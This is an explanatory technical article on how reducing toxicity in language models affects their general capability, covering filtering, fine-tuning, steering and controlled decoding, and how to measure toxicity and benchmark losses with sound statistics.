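# How Reducing Toxicity Affects the General Capability of Language Models

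## What toxicity reduction changes in a language model

Toxicity reduction is any change to a language model, or to the way it runs, that makes it produce less text that is rude, hateful, threatening or obscene. Many papers call it detoxification. Developers do it because models trained on web text learn to reproduce the toxic language in it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about 77,000 harmless sentence openings. For 48% of them, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

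Reducing a model's toxicity usually also affects its non-toxic text. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, less toxic. The share of toxic continuations fell from 23.0% to 15.2%, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge that doesn't require toxic language, also fell from 35.1% to 33.6%. This capability loss is an example of what alignment researchers call the alignment tax.

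### How a model picks the next word

A language model takes some text and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Decoding is the loop in which software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which number in the billions in most current models. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and, after each prediction, adjusting them so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a chosen set of texts or with a chosen reward.

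*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "his", as in "his coat", or "her", which would make the sentence describe an assault. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "her", 0.3 to "his" and 0.1 to "the" (invented numbers that ignore the rest of the vocabulary). A developer who wants to lower the probability of "her" can intervene at four points.

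Developers can filter toxic text out of the training data before pretraining by scoring every document with a toxicity classifier and removing those with high scores. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) did this to C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. This method requires a new pretraining run, so it can't be applied to a finished model.

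A developer can change a finished model's weights by training it further. The simple method is to train it only on harmless text. With reinforcement learning, the model completes a prompt many times, a classifier scores each completion, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the harmless completions more probable. The model then uses the changed weights for every later prompt, including those on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

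**Internal signals.** On its way through the model's layers the prompt takes the form of long lists of numbers, the activations. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a shift to some of these numbers while the model runs, along a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, applied such shifts to 30 of the 384 attention heads in a small model, Olmo-1B. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.)

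**Output probabilities.** Controlled decoding changes the probabilities after the model has computed them, which here are 0.6 for "her", 0.3 for "his" and 0.1 for "the". Liu and colleagues fine-tune two helper models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. They multiply each token's probability by the harmless helper's probability divided by the toxic helper's. If the harmless helper gives "her" 0.2 and the toxic one gives it 0.6, the factor is one third. If the factor for each of the other words is 2, the new probabilities are 0.2 for "her", 0.6 for "his" and 0.2 for "the". Gehman and colleagues also tried a cruder method, a blocklist that sets the probability of swearwords to zero. It would not change the probabilities in this example, because "her" would not be on the list.

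Developers can also reduce toxicity without changing the model, either by asking for polite output in the prompt or by checking each finished text and discarding toxic ones. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Responsible LLMs*, consider checking finished text promising for preserving performance, but warn that generating replacements can take a lot of time and computation. Asking for polite output is easy but unreliable: when Li and colleagues did so with a model pretrained on clean data, average toxicity fell from 41 to 32 on a 100-point scale for prompts about demographic groups, but stayed at 31 on RealToxicityPrompts.

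How far did the distribution move in the "grabbed" example? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token, take the new probability times the natural logarithm of new over old, then add up the results:

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.220 + 0.416 + 0.139 = 0.335

Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the old and new distributions in the same example gives a different value, 0.382. An ideal toxicity reduction would produce a large divergence after "he grabbed" and almost none after "The capital of France is". Developers can push towards that ideal by adding a penalty to the training objective for divergence from the original model on ordinary text.

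### What the toxicity and capability scores count

Most studies score toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit built to moderate comment sections. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and studies commonly count 0.5 and above as toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is nastier.

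In this literature, "toxic" means that a classifier gave the text a high score. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explicitly uses the word for documents that trigger the classifier, whatever a human reader would think of them. Meng and colleagues got their 23.0% and 15.2% from an alternative to Perspective, the classifier released with ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Researchers will soon need such alternatives, because Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

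Researchers mostly measure general capability with multiple-choice tests. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25%, so Llama-7B's 35.1% is only about 10 points better than chance. The larger LLaMA2-13b scored 55.7% in *DESTEIN* (2024), a study of activation steering. Commonsense reasoning tests cover everyday situations. In PIQA the model chooses between two ways of doing a physical task, in HellaSwag it picks the plausible next event, and in WinoGrande it identifies whom or what a pronoun refers to. Researchers usually average the scores from several of these tests, and Llama-7B's average in the experiments by Meng and colleagues was 75.6%.

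These tests usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. A method that shifts probabilities can therefore lower the score even if the model's prose reads exactly as before.

### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

An older check, which takes less compute, measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to each token in a passage written by a person, given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the three tokens of a very short passage had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average would be 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean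 better prediction.

Small numerical differences in loss correspond to substantial differences in how well a model predicts text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, strong steering raised the loss of the model pretrained on clean data from 2.60 to 2.88, which raises perplexity from about 13.5 to 17.8. Welbl and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on their most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data.

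Papers use the word perplexity for two different measurements. The definition above applies the altered model to human text. Liu and colleagues instead have the altered model generate text and compute that text's perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-2's output scored 25.5, and the output of their method with the largest helpers scored 32.4. This measures fluency, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of geography and still score well.

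Serious damage can barely change even the loss on human text, as Welbl and colleagues show mathematically. If a filter on the model's outputs lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a document of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, a filter that passes only one in a thousand texts about female actors practically stops the model from producing them. Yet the loss per token on a 500-token document about a female actor rises by no more than 0.014, because the factor of a thousand is spread over 500 tokens.

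The older literature relies heavily on perplexity. Gehman and colleagues used it to confirm that their altered models were still reasonable language models. Liu and colleagues reported toxicity, perplexity, output diversity and human ratings. There was probably little else to measure at first, since GPT-2 would have scored close to chance on MMLU. Welbl and colleagues also ran LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and found that their strictest filter cut accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9%. Wang et al. (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, went further and reported both perplexity and average accuracy on a set of tasks that included question answering and commonsense reasoning.

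Most direct evidence on knowledge and reasoning dates from 2023 onwards. Longpre and colleagues tested filtered models on about 30 question-answering datasets. *DESTEIN* added MMLU and criticized existing work for often concentrating on linguistic quality. Several papers from 2026 include such tests as standard. *Detoxification for LLM* uses MMLU, and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* covers commonsense reasoning and factual questions. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that steering lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 51.4% to 48.4%. Most models in these later studies have 13 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

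### Why harmless text suffers too

Researchers have offered four explanations for capability loss. They are compatible with one another, and later sections test each against the experiments.

Toxicity filtering leaves the model with less text to learn from. A filter removes whole documents, including any history, medicine or plot they contain along with the insults. Longpre and colleagues found that high-toxicity documents in C4 were on average 2.5 times as long as the other documents, and that books scored high on both toxicity and text quality. Most of their question-answering scores fell after toxicity filtering, and they say the smaller training set may be the reason. But filtering for quality also shrank the training set, and most scores rose, so the amount of data alone cannot explain both results.

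Fine-tuning also reduces general capability, even though it removes nothing from the pretraining data, probably because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. The weights that produce the 0.6 for "her" also help answer questions about tax law, so an update meant to change one also changes the other. A model trained for long enough on a small, narrow dataset loses abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Meng and colleagues expected this from training on toxicity data alone, so they mixed in an equal share of Wikipedia text.

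Activation steering changes no weights, so shared weights cannot explain its side effects. Li and colleagues point instead to the model's internal signals. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, which they call entanglement. Steering a model away from toxicity therefore affects other concepts too.

The last explanation is that the model inherits the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier selects the documents to drop, supplies the reward or labels the examples that define a steering direction. Some of these mistakes are systematic. Perspective learned from online comments, and classifiers trained on such data tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. Welbl and colleagues found that, after the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the outputs still scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".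 Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from the strongly altered models to be harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) attributes a loss of ability to the same kind of mistake. The altered models became worse at continuing text in African American English because the methods often treated the dialect itself as toxic.

A guiding signal can also fail because the text is unlike its training data. Meng and colleagues trained theirs on ToxiGen data. When they applied it to all their text, including Wikipedia, Llama-7B's MMLU score dropped from 35.1% to 30.4%. They then used the signal only on the toxicity data and, on the Wikipedia text, penalised divergence from the original model instead. With this change, the MMLU score was 33.9%, and the share of toxic continuations was only slightly higher, at 14.2% compared with 13.6%.

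## Measuring toxicity and capability before and after

To find out what a toxicity reduction cost, developers run the same tests on the base model and on the altered model and keep everything else the same. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the prompts, the sampling settings, the toxicity classifier and the largest acceptable capability loss.
2. Generate continuations from both models and score them all with the same version of the classifier.
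3. Give both models the same capability questions and save the result for each question, not just the average.
4. Calculate the change in each score and how much of it could be noise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the method at several strengths.

Repeating the measurements at several settings matters because most methods have a setting that trades lower toxicity for more damage to capability. If researchers test two methods at one arbitrary setting each, they are mostly comparing the settings. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) varied the strength of their controlled decoding and plotted toxicity against fluency. Such a plot shows how much fluency is lost with each method at the same level of toxicity.

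### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves, and researchers report results for these separately.

The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and a classifier scores each one for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on harmless prompts, compared with 0.75 and 88% on toxic ones.

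Both numbers depend only on the most toxic of 25 continuations. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts as toxic, although only 4% of its continuations are. Some researchers therefore also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score as toxic.

The number of tries has a large effect on toxicity probability. If a model has a 2.6% chance of writing something toxic on each try, its toxicity probability is 48% over 25 tries (1 − 0.974²⁵) and 23% over 10. Gehman and colleagues drew 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, which is very slow, and 25 for the other methods. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on harmless prompts, 17%, but that figure is low at least partly because PPLM had fewer tries.

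A paper's definitions of these terms are also worth checking against its results. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score over several outputs. But for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.75% and a maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The 98.75% makes more sense as a share of prompts. Because that figure is already close to 100%, a second model could be considerably more toxic and barely score higher.

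### The ToxiGen rate

The *ToxiGen* dataset covers hostility expressed without swearing. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write its 274,186 statements, about half of them toxic. Some 98% contain no slurs or swearwords. To measure a model's ToxiGen rate, researchers prompt it with statements from the dataset and report the percentage of its continuations that ToxiGen's own classifier labels toxic. Meng and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and 32-token continuations.

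Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) breaks the rate down by group. For the original Llama-7B, it ranges from 16.6% for prompts about people with physical disabilities to 30.7% for prompts about Mexicans. The unweighted average over the 13 groups is 23.0%, the same as the baseline that Meng and colleagues reported, even though Meta used a cleaned-up version of the prompts. For Falcon-7B, another open model, Meta's average is 14.5% and Meng and colleagues' baseline is 14.0%. This agreement suggests that different teams can reproduce each other's toxicity scores if they use a classifier with fixed weights.

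The ToxiGen rate is of little use for models that have already had extensive safety training. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat scored 0% for every group, so their rates cannot fall any further. *Llama 2* also cautions that most such tests were designed for models that have only been pretrained, and that they may not include prompts written to provoke toxic output.

### Separate classifiers for guiding and judging

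Many toxicity reduction methods use a classifier as a guide. If researchers then measure the result with the same classifier, they can't tell whether the model's text is less toxic or just exploits the classifier's errors.

To generate hateful text that a classifier would miss, Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with toxic statements and, at each word, favoured continuations that the classifier scored as harmless. Some of the output was harmless, but some was still hateful and went undetected, which made it useful for a dataset of difficult examples. Controlled decoding for toxicity reduction works in essentially the same way, so it can produce the same kind of text by accident.

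Meng and colleagues used the ToxiGen classifier both as the reward for reinforcement learning and to measure toxicity, so the drop in toxicity they found may overstate the improvement. They acknowledge that a model can learn superficial shortcuts from a poor classifier.

Troshin and colleagues used a better design. They trained their guide on online comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition, then judged the results with Perspective and with an unrelated open-weight classifier. The relative results were the same with both. The open-weight classifier is probably the stronger check, since Perspective also comes from Jigsaw and may share some of the guide's mistakes. Researchers should also have people rate a sample of the continuations, partly because classifiers can score broken text as non-toxic.

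### Drift in Perspective's scores

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after the dataset's release. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

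The drift also affected UDDIA, a toxicity reduction method published only a few months earlier. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same outputs. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from a change in the classifier. The drift affected some models more than others. On HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks models from least to most toxic, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

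Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison, including those from earlier papers, and recording the date. They also found that keeping the prompts' old toxic and non-toxic labels makes models look less toxic than they are under the current version of the scoring tool.

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February, and nobody will be able to rescore texts with it after the shutdown. A new project should use a classifier whose weights the researchers can store with their results. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran the 25-continuation protocol with the ToxiGen classifier. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) used the open classifier Detoxify on 1,199 especially provocative prompts. Scores from these classifiers aren't comparable with the Perspective scores in older papers, so researchers have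 to rerun the base model and any rival methods.

### Scoring MMLU and the commonsense tests

An MMLU prompt usually starts with five solved examples, followed by the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". The testing software can either choose whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, or let the model write an answer and look for a letter in the text.

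Commonsense tests mostly score a model using the likelihood it assigns to each whole answer. For HellaSwag, the software attaches each of the four endings to the description, adds up the log probabilities of the ending's tokens and picks the ending with the highest total. It often divides by length first, because longer endings otherwise have lower totals. Meng and colleagues averaged scores on PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ, the last of which consists of yes/no questions about short passages.

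For a fine-tuned model, either likelihood scoring or generating answers works, since the changed weights affect every probability. For controlled decoding, the choice can determine the result. Controlled decoding changes the probabilities in the loop that draws tokens, and likelihood scoring never runs that loop. If the software reads the base model's own probabilities, the measured capability loss will be exactly zero, whatever the method does to the answers the model generates.

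Applying the method to the probabilities before scoring avoids this, but it can give the correct HellaSwag ending a total probability of zero, even if the base model ranked it above the other three. Many decoders, including the one that Troshin and colleagues used, set the probability of all but the most likely tokens to zero at each step, and a single excluded token reduces the whole ending's probability to zero. A blocklist does the same to any ending that contains a listed word.

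Having the model generate a single letter mostly avoids this problem, but it is an easy test to pass, because a method that makes insults less likely is unlikely to affect whether the model picks A or C. Having the model write a full worked answer with the method switched on is closer to real use.

Meng and colleagues found that controlled decoding lowered Llama-7B's MMLU score by four points, so they must have applied the control at some point during scoring. They say only that they followed the standard evaluation scripts, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

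Activation steering needs a similar check. If the software shifts activations only for tokens the model generates, likelihood scoring will again show no loss, because the model generates no tokens during scoring.

### How small a loss the tests can detect

A model's accuracy depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

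√(p(1 − p)/n)

Llama-7B scored 35.1% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the standard error is √(0.351 × 0.649/14,042) = 0.0040, or 0.40 percentage points. With the same score on 1,000 questions, it would be 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 0.8 points for the full test and 3.0 points for 1,000 questions.

A difference between two scores contains the noise of both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 0.57 points for the full test and 2.1 points for 1,000 questions. Reinforcement learning lowered Llama-7B's score by 1.5 points. That drop is 2.6 standard errors on the full test, which is unlikely to be chance, but it would be only 0.7 on 1,000 questions, too small to distinguish from noise.

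Researchers can detect much smaller losses by comparing the models question by question. Suppose a base model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the altered model answers 570. Treated as two separate scores, the loss is 3.0 points with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 7.3, so it could easily be zero. Now suppose the saved results show that the altered model got 40 questions wrong that the base model had got right, and 10 right that the base model had got wrong. The two models agree on the other 950, so those questions add almost nothing to the noise. If b is the share of questions lost and c the share gained, the standard error of the loss is

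√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n) = √((0.05 − 0.0009)/1,000) = 0.007

Pairing the two models' results on each question narrows the interval to 1.6 to 4.4 points, using the same answers. Pairing helps when both models tend to miss the same questions, and an altered model is usually very similar to its base model. In this example, the correlation between their results is 0.9.

The table below shows the smallest true loss that a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting (2.8 standard errors), for a model that scores about 35%. The paired column assumes a correlation of 0.9.

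| Questions | Standard error of one score | Detectable loss, separate scores | Detectable loss, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 6.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

Many published losses are smaller than this. *CausalDetox*, for example, reported a three-point fall on GSM8K. If the test used all 1,319 questions, that is about 1.5 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The loss may well be real, but the two averages don't establish it.

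Sampling answers adds another source of noise, because the model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. Likelihood scoring doesn't have it. When answers are sampled, researchers can reduce this noise by averaging the results of several answers to each question. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly) just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test.

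The formula also underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Toxicity tests have the same problem because twenty-five continuations of one prompt are not independent, so n should be the number of prompts. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that handles both paired and grouped data.

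These calculations apply to the toxicity scores too. The ToxiGen rates for the two versions of Meng and colleagues' own method differ by 0.6 points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points without pairing, so there is no good evidence that either version is less toxic than the other.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two precautions. The first is to run the whole analysis on two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so if the analysis regularly finds a significant one, the analysis is wrong. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference counts as no difference. Otherwise a developer might report "no significant loss" as "no loss", when the test simply had too few questions to detect one. A developer who would accept a loss of one point should claim success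 only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below one point. With the 1,000 questions above, the interval extends 1.4 points either way, so even a measured loss of zero wouldn't be enough.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

More test questions don't help detect a loss of capability if the base model is already guessing. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, Falcon-7B scored 27.2% on MMLU, about two points above chance, so its score would barely fall even if it lost everything it knew. The commonsense tests are more informative for this model because it averaged 76.1% on them, while guessing would average about 44%.

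Losses also look small when scores are somewhat above chance. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and picks at random from four options for the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. On this simple assumption, Llama-7B could answer 13.5% of the questions without guessing before reinforcement learning and 11.5% afterwards. The 1.5-point fall in its score therefore corresponds to losing about 15% of the answers it could give without guessing.

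The best models have scored above 90% on MMLU since 2024, and some of their remaining errors come from mistakes in the answer key. Such a model could become noticeably worse at difficult reasoning and still answer most MMLU questions correctly.

A 2026 evaluation should therefore add harder tests, chosen so that the base model scores well above chance and well below 100%. For a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro is a reasonable choice. It has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, so guessing scores little more than 10%. Mathematics tests such as GSM8K and the harder MATH are also suitable, because the model has to write its own answer and can rarely guess it. The strongest models do very well on all of these tests, so developers should try them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions written by experts, and on long agentic tasks, such as fixing bugs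 in real software.

Hard tests often have few questions. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has only 198, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. Pairing and repeated sampling are particularly important for tests this small.

### What perplexity can stand in for

Perplexity on human-written text can show a loss even when a model's benchmark scores are already near chance, so developers can use it to rule out settings that do obvious damage before they run the slower tests. But it can't replace tests of knowledge or reasoning, as the example of texts about female actors showed.

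The choice of test text also matters. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* examines direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The researchers generated the training pairs from prompts in Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on Wikitext-2 too. They also measured how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared with the originals. A model could pass both checks because it was trained on similar text, yet have become worse at predicting code or conversation. Developers should measure perplexity on several kinds of text that were not used to reduce toxicity.

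The perplexity of a model's output under a second model isn't a fully reliable measure even of fluency, because repetitive text also gets low perplexity. Troshin and colleagues also used MAUVE, which measures how much the altered model's output as a whole differs from the base model's.

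## Filtering toxic text out of the training data

Measuring how much filtering reduces a model's capability is expensive, because a fair comparison needs at least two models pretrained from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on all of it. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare toxicity filters with other ways of choosing data. Welbl and colleagues trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each, one on all of C4 and the others on three filtered versions of it.

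### Word lists and classifier thresholds

The crudest filter is a word list. The original C4 dataset excluded every page that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Filtering this way takes almost no computation, but it also removes court reports that quote a slur and misses contempt expressed in polite language.

A classifier scores each document as a whole, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Longpre and colleagues tried both kinds of filter on a copy of C4 without the word list applied. They combined three tests into one measure of toxic generation: RealToxicityPrompts with toxic prompts, the same test with harmless prompts, and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. The word list removed 21% of the data and lowered toxic generation by 26%, while the Perspective classifier with a threshold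 of 0.7 removed 14% and lowered it by 24%. Results were similar on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include books, code and research papers, where the list removed 29% of the data for a 28% reduction and Perspective with a threshold of 0.5 removed 19% for a 27% reduction. In both collections, the list removed about 50% more text than Perspective for nearly the same reduction in toxic generation.

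Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. A lower threshold removes more toxic text, but the additional documents it removes come from the middle of the scale, where the classifier is least certain. Welbl and colleagues used even lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They warn that Jigsaw's work on reducing the classifier's biases focused on higher scores, so it may not help in this range.

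The same toxicity threshold can remove very different shares of the data in different studies. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4 with a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues needed 0.7 to remove about the same share. Only 0.6% of documents in the first team's copy of C4 scored 0.5 or more, compared with 24% above 0.5 in the second team's copy. The first copy had already been filtered with the word list, but that can explain only part of the difference. The list removes 21% of the data, so even if all of that text scored above 0.5, nearly 4% of the text left in the second copy would too. The teams may also have scored long documents differently. A developer who borrows a threshold should therefore check what share of their own data it removes.

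### The loss in question answering

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model to answer questions and scored it on datasets from several domains. The table shows the percentage change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4. The contrast sets are existing questions that people altered slightly to make them harder.

| Questions | Threshold 0.95 (98% of data kept) | 0.9 (95%) | 0.7 (86%) | 0.5 (76%) | 0.3 (61%) |
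|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Books | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Commonsense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Contrast sets | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

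The average score falls with each increase in filtering, but the effect varies by domain. Scores fall most on questions based on Wikipedia and web text. Biomedical scores fall by 3% when the filter removes the most toxic 5% of the data, then fall little further, possibly because the filter removes frank text about bodies and sex early. Commonsense scores rise by up to 2.9% under light filtering, then fall as filtering increases.

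Each column comes from a single pretraining run, and the commonsense row uses only three datasets and the books row only one. The paper also reports results for a model trained on unfiltered C4 in two places, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters. On one test of recognizing offensive posts, the score is 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other. Differences of a percent or two in individual cells therefore mean little, including most of the rise in commonsense scores. The steady decline in the average is better evidence.

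Stricter filtering reduced toxic generation more, but it also hurt question answering more. A threshold of 0.95 left toxic generation unchanged, while 0.7 lowered it by 24% and 0.3, the strictest setting, by 52%. At 0.3, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. At thresholds from 0.7 down to 0.3, toxic generation fell by 17% to 20% for every 1% lost in question answering, so no threshold in that range offers a clearly better trade-off than the others.

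These scores come from fine-tuned models, as is usual for models of this size. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions may repair some of the damage from filtering, and most people now use models by prompting them instead. Longpre and colleagues suspect that results with prompting would be similar, but they didn't test this.

### Models that can't recognize toxicity

Filtering also makes a model worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters for moderation. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models as toxicity classifiers on three datasets and measured the chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. The strictest filter lowered the average score by 5.2%. Almost all of the loss was on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where the score on the hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, the score fell only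 from 91.1 to 90.2.

Welbl and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a simple toxicity detector on their models' internal signals. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. Some toxicity reduction methods rely on the model to detect its own toxic output, so strict filtering could make them less effective.

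The best toxicity recognition scores came from an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores (below 0.06). Recognition improved by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%, but toxic generation rose by 15.6%. Longpre and colleagues recommend this filter for models that will moderate content. More generally, they advise developers to preserve the ability to recognize toxicity during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards by other means.

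### Which text becomes harder to predict

Prediction loss shows in more detail what a filtered model has missed, because researchers can measure it separately on each kind of text. In the table of results from Welbl and colleagues, the first three result columns show loss per token, and the last shows the toxicity probability on harmless prompts. Low-toxicity web pages score under 0.1, and high-toxicity pages score 0.5 or more.

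| Model and training data | Low-toxicity web | High-toxicity web | Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, all of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% | 44% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% | 28% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% | 20% |
| 1.4B, threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% | 17% |
| 417M, all of C4 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% | not reported |

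Even the mildest filter makes toxic text much harder to predict. The loss of 3.16 corresponds to a perplexity of 23.6, up from 13.7, and is higher than that of a model less than a third the size trained on the unfiltered data. On low-toxicity pages, the first two filters make almost no difference. The strictest filter raises the loss by 0.17, but the low-toxicity category includes pages scoring up to 0.1, and this filter removed those above 0.05.

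LAMBADA accuracy drops much more sharply than one would expect from the losses. The most strictly filtered model still predicts Wikipedia slightly better than the small model, but its LAMBADA accuracy is seven points lower. LAMBADA's passages come from novels. Books score higher for toxicity than any other source Longpre and colleagues examined, so a filter that strict probably removes most fiction.

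The mildest filter setting seems to offer much the best trade-off between toxicity and accuracy. It cut toxicity probability from 44% to 28% and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points. Going from there to the strictest setting cut toxicity probability by another 11 points but lowered accuracy by a further 13.6. Filtering the unfiltered model's outputs worked better still, reducing toxicity probability to 5% with no retraining. Welbl and colleagues had that model generate up to four continuations and kept the first one that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless.

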